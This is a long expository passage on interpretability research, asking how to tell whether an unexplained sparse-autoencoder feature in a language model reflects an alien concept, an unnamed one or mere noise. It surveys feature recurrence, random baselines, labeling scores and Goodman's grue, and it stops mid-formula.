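# How to tell whether a learned concept is alien or only unlabeled

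## What a learned concept is, and three ways it can lack a human counterpart

A neural network gets its abilities from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve its outputs. The categories by which the network sorts its inputs form during this process, without anyone writing them in. A *learned concept* is a way of grouping or responding to cases that a network acquires in training and uses to produce its outputs. Some learned concepts look familiar. The philosopher Freiesleben (2023) recounts in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that researchers have found parts of image classifiers that respond to wheels or to grass. Other learned concepts match no existing word, and researchers in interpretability, the study of the insides of networks, disagree about what to make of them. Such a concept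 may be one that people could already understand but English has no word for, one that people would have to learn something to understand, or one that no human mind could understand. The word "alien" suggests the third possibility, though writers also use it for the first two.

### A pair of features that nobody can name

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes two features, numbered 7541 and 2009, that alternate in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In one text, the switch between them separates facts about casinos from a passage on looking for a buyer. In another, it separates healthcare from a press conference. No English word covers casinos and healthcare but excludes buyers and press conferences, and it is hard to think of a phrase that does.

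We can conclude very little from the missing name alone. The pair might represent a general property too abstract for anyone to have noticed. It might work like a register in a computer, holding a value that changes with the text, in which case we can describe it plainly as "which of the current topics is active now". Or it might be a noisy mixture of several other features, with no concept to name.

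To test the register idea, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's internal activity toward one feature or the other while it generated text. A second language model then judged which feature's typical passages the generated text resembled. The judge answered "unclear" about 4 percent of the time when those passages came from the same text and 71 percent of the time when they came from other texts. A general property should show up across texts, so this result favors the register idea. It isn't conclusive, because the judge may have missed a property that people would also miss, a possibility Sun and colleagues leave open.

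Sun and colleagues were able to explain a different feature in the same model, number 14325. It belongs to a group of features that are hard to interpret from the words that activate them. But when the researchers deleted it, the model's uncertainty about the next word changed sharply, and the combined activity of 14325 and its partner feature rises and falls with that uncertainty. English already had a phrase for the feature, and the researchers found it by looking at what the feature does instead of when it fires. They explained fewer than half of the frequently active features they set out to study, and nobody knows what the others are. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the same two possibilities for single neurons that resist explanation. Such a neuron may mix many concepts, or it may represent one that humans "don't understand or have words for".

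### Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers called an activation, which has about two thousand entries in Gemma 2 2B. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A *direction* in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the entries, and a single number measures how far an activation extends along it. Much interpretability work assumes that this number can measure how strongly a concept is present.

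Individual neurons would be easier to inspect, but most of them respond to several unrelated things, apparently because networks pack more concepts into a layer than it has neurons. Researchers therefore use *dictionary learning*, which breaks the activity down into many features of which only a few are active at once. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second and much simpler network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations. Given an activation x, it computes

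f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), then x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here f is a long list of feature values, σ is a function that sets most of them to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping f sparse, for example by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of its entries. Sun and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features in one experiment. Each feature's direction is its column in W_dec. Features 7541 and 2009 have nearly opposite directions, so they mark the two ends of a single line.

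The sparse autoencoder supplies numbers without saying what they mean. Somebody, these days usually another language model, has to read the texts on which a feature is strongly active and propose a description. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a feature as one of the numerical values that represent an input, and a concept as a qualitative characteristic specified by a description in natural language. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) defines a feature as an activation pattern "that can be interpreted". Both definitions are sensible for their purposes, but they rule out concepts that English cannot state, so anyone who adopts them can't go on to ask whether a network has any.

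In a more neutral usage, a *feature* is any direction or unit that researchers treat as carrying a concept, whether or not it does. Freiesleben gives two conditions for a part of the model to carry a concept, and neither requires humans to have a word for the concept. The part must be active when instances of the concept are present, and removing or altering it must change the role the concept plays in the model's predictions.

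### Unnamed, learnable, inaccessible

An *unnamed concept* has no single word, but people can already state it with the words they have. For example, German has the word *übermorgen*, while English uses the phrase "the day after tomorrow". Networks seem to contain many unnamed concepts. In the forum thread *Could LLMs help generate new concepts in human language*, one reader of a public catalogue of features from GPT-2, an early language model, reports many that made sense as a group but had no exact word in any language the reader spoke. The report gives no examples, so it is weak evidence. Unnamed concepts also differ from what Peng and colleagues call "unknown" concepts, which a researcher could not have specified beforehand. Their example is surprise, a familiar concept that might turn out to predict clicks on headlines without the researcher having expected it to.

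A *learnable concept* is one that people cannot yet state or use but could acquire through training, new theory or new terms. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the Korean *jeong* as an example. Her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) describes it as something between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. She adds that a listener who really wanted to understand it would first need to hear a good deal about Korean culture. Her short description may be enough for an English speaker to follow a conversation about jeong, but they would need to know more to recognize it between two neighbors.

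An *inaccessible concept* is one that no human could acquire, given a stated standard for having the concept and stated aids. There is no uncontested example, partly because any description that gets the concept across shows that it was accessible. A failed description leaves only a pointer to the concept, such as a feature number or a set of inputs, and a record of people who did not learn it. Their failure usually has a more ordinary explanation than inaccessibility. Kim mentions one study in which no chess grandmaster learned certain concepts taken from the program AlphaZero, but the grandmasters had only example positions and the program's moves to learn from.

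Adversarial examples provide another candidate. Noise too faint for a person to see can make an image classifier label a panda a gibbon. One explanation is that the classifier relies on patterns that people never use but that predict the label in ordinary photographs. Freiesleben treats it as an open question whether humans could in principle understand those patterns.

### Out of reach for whom?

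To test whether a concept is beyond people, we first have to specify, among other things, which people we mean. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. They point out that the AlphaZero researchers taught chess champions because the program's concepts were more likely to fall within a champion's zone. A beginner shown the same positions would presumably have learned nothing from them, but that would have been little evidence that the concepts were beyond people.

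In Vygotsky's account, help means a teacher or a more capable peer, but other aids shift the boundary too. A person who can't keep a forty-part definition in mind may easily apply it with a checklist. Whether that person has the concept depends on whether the checklist counts, so anyone who claims a concept is inaccessible has to specify which aids are allowed.

The concepts humans have also change over time. Freiesleben notes that *smartphone* was not a human concept a century ago, and now every child picks it up. He suspects that concepts are also lost, and that people 100,000 years ago had rich concepts about hunting that nobody understands any more. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a load of electronics and tries to explain how they work. The physicist would probably fail. But today's electrical engineers have much the same brains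 as that audience, so people's failure to learn a concept at one time doesn't show that humans can never learn it.

The last thing to specify is what counts as having a concept. Freiesleben distinguishes two roles of concepts: sorting things into those that fall under the concept and those that don't, and enabling people to perform certain tasks. He adds that people learn concepts by degrees, and gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but gets lost when one is negative. Spelling out the two roles gives four standards for having a concept, and the same child can meet some but not others.

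| Standard of possession | What the learner must do | A child partway through learning addition |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing cases | Tell instances from non-instances | Passes: picks out the word problems that call for adding |
| Applying it to new cases | Get unseen cases right | Passes with positive numbers, fails with negative ones |
| Reasoning with it | Combine it with other concepts and draw consequences | Fails: does not see that 7 + 5 = 12 also settles 12 − 5 |
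| Understanding why it works | Explain why the method gives the right result | Fails: carries the one because the teacher said so |

The standards in the table aren't necessarily in order of difficulty. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. Kim says that players can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, given pages of detail, but still don't know how to generalize it. Chess and Go players with good instincts can often apply an idea to new positions without being able to explain why it works. So "humans can't grasp this concept" may be true by one standard and false by another, and an experiment that tests only recognition doesn't show whether people understand the concept.

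### Machine concepts minus human concepts

The best-known picture of the whole problem is Kim's drawing of two overlapping circles, H for what humans can represent and M for what machines can. In a 2022 talk summarized in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she placed move 37 in M − H, the part of M outside H. She expects both the surprising harms and the most valuable lessons to come from that region. According to AIhub, her research aims to create a language between humans and machines that would make the overlap larger.

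This is an attractive research program, but it is too coarse as a classification because M − H mixes the three cases. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the AlphaZero study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) take H to be roughly what humans know and search M − H for new concepts and new connections between existing ones. A new connection between familiar concepts can often be stated in a sentence, so it would count as unnamed. Other items in M − H need teaching. A concept that no amount of teaching could convey would also fall in M − H, and the diagram would not distinguish it from the rest.

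The boundary of H also shifts. In her 2023 talk, Kim uses the circles to represent vocabularies and whatever those vocabularies can describe, which would put every unnamed concept inside H. Hewitt and colleagues also blur the boundary, since they expect even concepts in the overlap to differ between models and people on close inspection. A model's notion of sentiment, for example, would not be quite the same as a person's. Finding that a concept lies in M − H shows only that people do not have it at present.

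### What writers mean by "alien"

Usage of the word "alien" is just as mixed. Hewitt uses it loosely in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, where he describes the "alien concepts" that models derive from data. His first example is a style of very terse answers. When asked for a synonym, the model offered "lack". Hewitt finds that this odd synonym works better on the model than "single-sentence" does, but any English speaker can recognize a terse answer.

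In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) call a research direction alien when it is coherent but no existing group of researchers is well placed to propose it. Their system builds these directions by combining ideas from a vocabulary of 273, each drawn from published papers and summarized in English. The directions can therefore already be put into words, and Artiles and colleagues note that they may look obvious in hindsight.

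Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim take a middle position. They call AlphaZero's chess concepts "alien, but learnable", which makes sense if "alien" means unfamiliar but is a contradiction if it means inaccessible. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the word in different senses within a page, from ways of thinking "incommensurable" with ordinary ones to concepts that are merely more advanced. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) is stricter and separates ideas that humans were unlikely to formulate but can understand once they see them from the possibility that a machine's cognition rests on distinctions unavailable to humans. Some philosophers reserve the word for thoughts that differ from ours in how they are built, not only in what they are about.

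From here on, "alien" without qualification has the strict sense of inaccessible to humans, which raises the hard questions and takes the most work to establish. Researchers with an unexplained feature first have to check that it carries a concept at all, because noise is as hard to describe or teach as an alien concept would be. The next step is to describe the feature in existing words and measure whether the description does the same job as the feature. If that fails, people can study examples and then be tested on new cases. If they fail too, researchers have to rule out poor teaching, too little time and limited memory before concluding that humans can't grasp the concept. The philosophical dispute over whether any concept could lie beyond human thought becomes relevant only if none of these explains the failure, as does the separate possibility that the concept differs from human ones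 in its structure.

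## Checking that there is a concept to classify

A feature that nobody can label is weak evidence of a strange concept, because dictionary learning produces such features even where there is nothing strange. Training rewards a sparse autoencoder only for accuracy and sparsity. Researchers have mostly assumed that a dictionary that does well on both will contain the concepts the network uses.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that assumption on artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. Then they trained four current types of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. In the more realistic version, some directions came up far more often than others. All four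 types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but the best recovered only 43 percent of the true directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. The remaining features helped to reconstruct the activations but didn't match any of the directions that had generated them. If the same happens in a language model, a person reading the texts that activate such a feature may be looking for a shared concept that doesn't exist.

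### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real network, but researchers can run the same method on a network that cannot have learned any concepts and compare the results. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the learned parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on both the original and the randomized versions. A language model described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions picked out the words that activated those features. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped.

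The regularity probably comes from the text. A random network assigns the same word the same input code every time, and a feature can pick that up. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while features from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The usual score did not reflect this difference.

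Korznikov and colleagues got a similar result by handicapping the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained it on Gemma 2 2B but forced each feature to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The descriptions of its features scored 0.88, against 0.90 for normal training. The features still had some room to learn, which slightly weakens the result, because a direction can meet that condition and have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting point. Even so, a feature that responds to a describable set of words may reflect nothing the network learned, and there is even less evidence of learning when a feature is hard to describe.

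### Does the feature come back?

A more demanding check is to train the autoencoder again from a different random starting point, or seed, and see whether the feature reappears. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. They matched the two autoencoders' features one-to-one to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, and once using the decoder weights, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

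Only 42 percent of the features were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30 percent were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in a given dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, which let them estimate a recurrence rate for each feature:

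p = (number of other runs with a feature of similarity 0.7 or more) / 95.

About 52 percent of features had a rate of at least 0.95, and about 10 percent had a rate of 0.05 or less. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions. Neither study's figures measure the reliability of sparse autoencoders in general. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow and rises with longer training, and that an older type of autoencoder is more stable than the type they mainly used.

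Recurrence picks up a difference between trained and random models that description scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random parameters, the share of stable features collapsed, although many features still got good descriptions. In the trained model, they also deleted features from the reconstructions on held-out text, removing four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions.

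The amount of training data matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations from Gemma 2 2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations, one common type of autoencoder reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference did, but only 2 percent of its features had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million, 29 percent did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's individual features would reappear after retraining.

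A feature that doesn't recur is too unreliable to support a claim about an alien concept, but the network may still have the concept. One of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. That is a perfectly good concept, even though the second dictionary had no close counterpart.

### One feature that becomes three

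Changing the size of the dictionary raises a different problem, because a feature can disappear by splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recount an example from earlier work that involves base64, a scheme for writing binary data as strings such as "aGVsbG8gd29ybGQ". Imagine a researcher who has never heard of base64 and finds a feature that is active on these strings. It seems to respond to gibberish, though only some gibberish, and no description fits. In a larger dictionary, three features cover the same ground:

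| Where the small dictionary's feature is active | Feature in the larger dictionary |
|---|---|
| Letters in the strings | Letters in base64 |
| Digits in the strings | Digits in base64 |
| Strings that decode to ordinary characters | Encoded text in base64 |

The researcher now has three patterns that are easy to state, and looking up what they have in common is much easier than looking up the original puzzle.

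A search for the old feature could miss the three new features that replaced it if their directions are not similar enough. Suppose each pair of new directions has a cosine similarity of r, and the old feature pointed along their average. Its similarity to each of them is then √((1 + 2r)/3). If r is 0.6, this is 0.86, and a researcher using the usual threshold of 0.7 will find all three. If r is 0.1, it is 0.63, so the search finds no match, and the old feature looks like an accident of one training run even though it was the three new ones combined. It is therefore worth looking for several partial matches that together are active on the same texts before giving up on a feature.

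Larger dictionaries also merge concepts into single features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each color and shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because training favors having few active features and each input would then need only one. To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

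Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives canonical units, meaning a list of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Small dictionaries also miss features. When they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller, including one for the phrase "make sure". A feature's absence from a smaller dictionary is therefore hardly evidence against it. If it is missing from a larger one, the original feature was probably too coarse or too mixed to classify, and its parts are the next things to examine.

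### New texts and rival descriptions

Freiesleben's first condition is that a feature is active when the concept is present. People usually judge this from the texts on which the feature is most active, which are a small and highly selected sample. A pattern in twenty such texts may be a coincidence, so the researcher has to state the pattern and then check it on texts they did not use to find it.

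The pattern may be in a word's position or part of speech rather than its meaning. Sun and colleagues studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all words or word fragments. Many of these features look incoherent to someone reading the words. The researchers ran 5,000 passages through the model and compared activity along each feature's direction with the distance from the last period, the last line break and the start of the passage. Some features tracked position in the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Others, in early layers, were active mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

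Testing a feature on new texts of the same kind can't always show which of two descriptions fits it better. In ordinary writing, "distance from the last line break" and "distance from the start of the paragraph" nearly coincide, so a feature that tracks one will seem to track the other. Sun and colleagues separated them by inserting extra line breaks that did not start a new paragraph. The paragraph features did not respond to the insertions, which supports the second description. A good held-out test needs cases like these, where the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

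If a feature's activity follows no pattern on new texts, we can conclude only that the patterns proposed so far are wrong, since the right one may involve something that nobody thought to measure. The case that the feature is noise is much stronger if it also fails to recur.

### Changing the feature and watching the output

Freiesleben's second condition is causal. A feature might follow some property of the text perfectly and have no effect on anything.

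Pushing a network's activity far enough in almost any direction will disturb the output, so merely having an effect is too weak a standard. The researcher should say beforehand what ought to change and what ought to stay the same. Sun and colleagues, for example, studied feature 14325, which affects the model's uncertainty about the next word. Deleting it had a much larger effect than deleting 50 randomly chosen features. They suspected that the feature works through a step that rescales the activations, so they repeated the deletion with the rescaling held fixed. Most of the effect went away, as it should if they were right.

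A feature's effects can also help explain it when its triggers look random. In one of the model's last layers, Sun and colleagues calculated from the weights which next words each feature makes more or less likely. For 114 features, at least 90 of the 100 most affected words or fragments began with the same character. These features concern the first letter of the next word, so reading the words on which they are active would not have revealed much about them. They make up about a fifth of the frequently active features in that layer.

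Testing many features at once can mislead researchers. One standard test uses a search procedure to choose features, then replaces their values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues found that a normally trained dictionary scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on this test, while one with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. The random dictionary probably did so well because a search through tens of thousands of directions can find a combination that works even if no single direction carries a concept. A causal claim about one feature needs a test of that feature alone, with random directions for comparison.

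If deleting the feature changes nothing, we have no evidence that the model uses it. Before concluding that the model doesn't use it, we should check the texts on which the feature is active, because an average over all text will hide almost any effect of a rare feature. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features, for example, were active on about 0.2 percent of words on average.

### Grue, and when an odd grouping is one concept

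A feature may pass all these checks and still respond to an odd assortment of things. These may belong to one unfamiliar concept, or to several familiar ones that the same feature happens to represent.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman built a puzzle on a grouping of this kind. An object is *grue* if someone observes it before some future date t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. We expect emeralds first observed after t to be green, but "all emeralds are grue" implies that they will be blue. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. "Green" is projectible and "grue" isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning by induction requires distinguishing between the two sorts of predicate.

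*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts why we can't dismiss grue as artificial because its definition includes a date. Let *bleen* be the reverse of grue, with blue before t and green after. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, and would think our word was the artificial one. Goodman appealed instead to entrenchment, meaning that people have used "green" in their past predictions and have not used "grue". Philosophers have disputed whether this is enough, and *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that it isn't. W. V. Quine offered an evolutionary explanation, that green things look alike to us because noticing them was useful to our ancestors.

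Quine's explanation transfers to a network's concepts better than human entrenchment, which is the wrong test because it would disqualify every unnamed concept at the outset. Training changes a network so that its predictions improve, so a grouping that helped across many texts may be projectible *for the network* even if no person has ever used it. The test is whether the network treats new members of the group as it treats the old ones. If a feature covers A and B, one could train the network slightly to respond differently to A and then check whether its response to B also changes. If it does, and its responses to unrelated things don't, the network is treating A and B as instances of one thing. If its response to B stays the same, the set is probably gerrymandered.

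*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines structure as compressibility, so a system has structure if a description of what generates the observations is shorter than the observations themselves. By this standard, a grouping that needs a new clause for every case is suspect. A test based on length would be simpler, but length depends on the language, and "grue" is a short word for anyone who already has it. The paper's further requirement that a faithful explanation match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs is more useful here. The relevant question is therefore whether the network computes with one variable or several.

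The feature that marked casinos in one text and healthcare in another could be described as "casinos or healthcare." That description fits the texts seen so far, but it is grue-like because it doesn't help predict what the feature will mark in the next text. "Whichever of the current topics is active" can be used to predict this, and the steering results support it. The odd grouping came from the first description, and the feature itself seems to have a single function.

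The same applies to the base64 feature. Splitting into three doesn't make it gerrymandered, just as "bird" isn't gerrymandered for including both robins and owls. If the network treats the three parts alike for some purpose, the broad concept and the narrow ones are all real. Otherwise, we may say that the feature is a union, and each part has to be judged separately.

### Real concepts that fail the checks

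These checks can easily reject real concepts, because they mostly assume that a concept lies along a single direction, and some concepts may not. Leask and colleagues mention work on GPT-2 in which a cluster of features represents the days of the week as a circle. A circle spans two dimensions, so no single direction could represent the day of the week. An autoencoder has to cover the circle with several features, and there may be many equally good ways to do it.

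Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data how this can defeat the test of recurrence. They created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane had a recurrence rate of only about 0.25, though they were equally real. Different runs recovered the plane, but with different axes. A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues points to the same difficulty. It shows that autoencoders trained on more and more data will converge on the same features, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that there is a single best set of features to find.

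Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of the activation space, even though their individual directions differ. This is good evidence that many of them aren't pure noise, but not evidence of a hidden concept, since the region takes up roughly 60 percent of the available dimensions, far too much for one concept. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their artificial model does not prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

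When a feature fails to recur, the researcher should repeat the checks on the group of features around it. Sun and colleagues did this with the frequently active features in one layer. They removed the subspace those features span and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no frequently active features, whereas removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features had no such effect. The frequent activity, including that of features nobody has managed to explain, therefore comes from the network and not from the autoencoder.

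## Testing whether existing words can state it

Once a feature has passed the checks for a real concept, the easiest next step is to try describing it. The attempt can fail in three increasingly serious ways. English may have no single word for the concept, which is common and is almost no evidence that the concept is alien. It may have no short phrase either, so that an accurate description takes a page. Or nobody may find a description of any length that works. Only the last failure gives any reason to suspect an alien concept, and that reason is weak until someone has ruled out the possibility that the describer did a poor job.

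A description should let a person sort new cases as the feature does, and reading it should make the model behave much as it does when the concept is active. Nearly all the tests below have language models read the descriptions, so they are better evidence about models than about people.

### Meanings that languages leave without a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim mention the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which they describe as warmth, coziness and sometimes friendship in a social context. The description probably misses something, but an English speaker could use it to guess which of two cafés a Dutch friend would prefer.

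A gap like this may be an accident of history. Other gaps seem to occur in every language. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, discuss determiners, which are expressions such as "every", "many" and "few" that go in front of a noun. If many Amsterdammers ride a heavy bike to work, then many Amsterdammers ride a bike to work. "Many" is therefore upward monotone: a true sentence stays true when we widen the second group, here from riders of heavy bikes to riders of bikes. "Few" is downward monotone, because the inference runs the other way. If Q(A, B) stands for a determiner applied to groups A and B, the conditions are

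upward: if Q(A, B) and B ⊆ B′, then Q(A, B′);
downward: if Q(A, B) and B′ ⊆ B, then Q(A, B′).

"An even number of" meets neither condition, since one more cyclist makes a true sentence false and another makes it true again. "At least 6 or at most 2" also meets neither, because it is true of two cyclists, false of four and true of seven. In 1981 Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that no language has a simple, one-part determiner with a meaning like these. They allowed only monotone meanings and conjunctions of them, such as "exactly three", which means "at least three and at most three". If they are right, no language has a simple determiner for "an even number of", though English speakers can state the concept in those four words and learn it in primary school.

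The gap probably exists because such meanings are harder to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained neural networks to judge whether sentences with made-up determiners were true of a given scene. The networks usually learned "at least 4" sooner than "at least 6 or at most 2", though they weren't designed to favor monotone meanings. Later work on a much wider range of quantifiers found that less monotone ones took longer to learn. Adults in a large word-learning experiment also did better with "at least 3" than with "an even number". A rival explanation is that monotone meanings are simpler to write down in a basic logical code. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that ease of learning predicts monotonicity better than code length does, though the two are closely linked.

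Color words show a similar pattern. If two shades both count as green, so does every shade between them, and this seems to hold for color terms across languages. A category containing only brick red and pale turquoise would break the rule. No language is likely to have a single word for it, but five English words are enough to describe it.

We should expect any vocabulary to have gaps. Speakers have to remember each word, so languages lack words for meanings that speakers seldom need or can easily express by combining existing words. A network under different pressures may well learn a concept that no language has a word for.

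### Whether a name makes a category easier to learn

A missing word could still make a concept look harder than it is. In *Finding categories through words* (2020), Zettersten and Lupyan asked people to sort circles made of three colored slices into two categories. The color of one slice predicted the category perfectly, so the rule was equally simple for everyone. Half of the 50 participants saw colors that English speakers name consistently, such as blue and orange. The other half saw colors whose names people disagree on. Zettersten and Lupyan chose the colors so that the hard-to-name ones were about as easy to tell apart as the others.

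People learned the categories faster and more accurately when the colors were easy to name, by about one standard deviation. Six more experiments with colors and shapes found differences in the same direction, with effect sizes from 0.46 to 1.12. The smallest effect came from perhaps the best-controlled experiment, in which the easy-to-name and hard-to-name shapes were the same figures, rotated. Zettersten and colleagues (2023) found an effect of 1.06 in adults and 0.57 in children. Zettersten and Lupyan favor the explanation that people learn such rules by testing hypotheses, and that "it's the red ones" is easier to think of than "it's the pinkish-purplish ones".

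These experiments concern words that people already have for the parts of a rule, not new names for the whole category. In 2007 Lupyan and two colleagues reported that people learned new categories faster when they also learned labels for them. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026) repeated the study in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning* and did not find the advantage. FORRT's *Language is not Just for Talking*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the replication as failed. One failed replication doesn't settle the question, but for now there is better evidence for breaking a machine's concept into parts with familiar names than for inventing a name for the whole.

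### How automatic labeling works

After a labeling model generates a description of a feature, a scoring model uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other texts.

There are three common ways to score the predictions. In simulation, the scoring model predicts the feature's activity word by word, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In detection, it judges whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some words marked and judges whether those words fit the description. Detection and fuzzing often use balanced accuracy,

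½ × (share of true cases accepted + share of false cases rejected),

so that guessing earns 0.5.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports typical results, with median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. The scoring model's positive answers were right 85 percent of the time, but it missed 36 percent of the true cases, so many of the descriptions were probably too narrow. For comparison, an untrained dictionary scored about 0.55 in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

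Scores like these can be high for reasons unrelated to the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. The catalogue cuts each active passage around the point where the feature is strongest, so the peak falls on the middle word in 91 percent of these passages. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle word is marked scored 0.979 without using the description, while language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the catalogue's code. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on that reconstruction, and it scored 0.969.

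The descriptions do carry some information. Chen cut new passages at random points, which removes the clue, and gave them to a commercial scoring model. The model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activity of 49 features, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. Chen also did not find that the clue changed how the features ranked. A labeling score therefore means little by itself, and researchers should always compare it with the score of a description taken from another feature.

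### What a low score can mean

A label may fail because of the examples used to write it. Suppose a feature responds to dogs but most strongly to puppies. A labeling model given only the strongest cases will produce the label "puppies", which misses most of the dogs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* found that drawing examples from the whole range of activity gave significantly better scores than using only the strongest cases.

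*From Input to Output* (2026) has a test that would catch this mistake. A language model writes prompts that fit the description and should activate the feature, along with closely related prompts that should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates. For the puppy description, every prompt about puppies might activate the feature, giving a rate of 1. But prompts about adult dogs would activate it too, and if only a fifth of the related prompts failed to activate it, the score would be 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2, or 0.33. The method also scores a separate description of how the output changes when researchers increase the feature's activation, so features whose triggers look random, like the first-letter ones in Gemma 2 2B, can still score well.

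A description may also fail because of limitations in the describing model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the describing model can put it into words. A different describing model, or the same one trained differently, may succeed where the first failed.

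Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label may capture only something that goes along with the concept. A description that scores well therefore still needs test cases that separate the two, like the extra line breaks that Sun and colleagues inserted. After a low score, researchers should try other examples and other describers, and check the feature's effects, before treating the score as evidence about the concept.

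### Rebuilding an activation from English

Labeling takes one feature at a time, so it can't tell us how much of a network's activity English could convey altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, come closer to measuring that. They trained one copy of a model to turn an activation h into a few short paragraphs of English, and another copy to turn those paragraphs back into an activation ĥ. The measure of success is the share of variance the reconstruction recovers,

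1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

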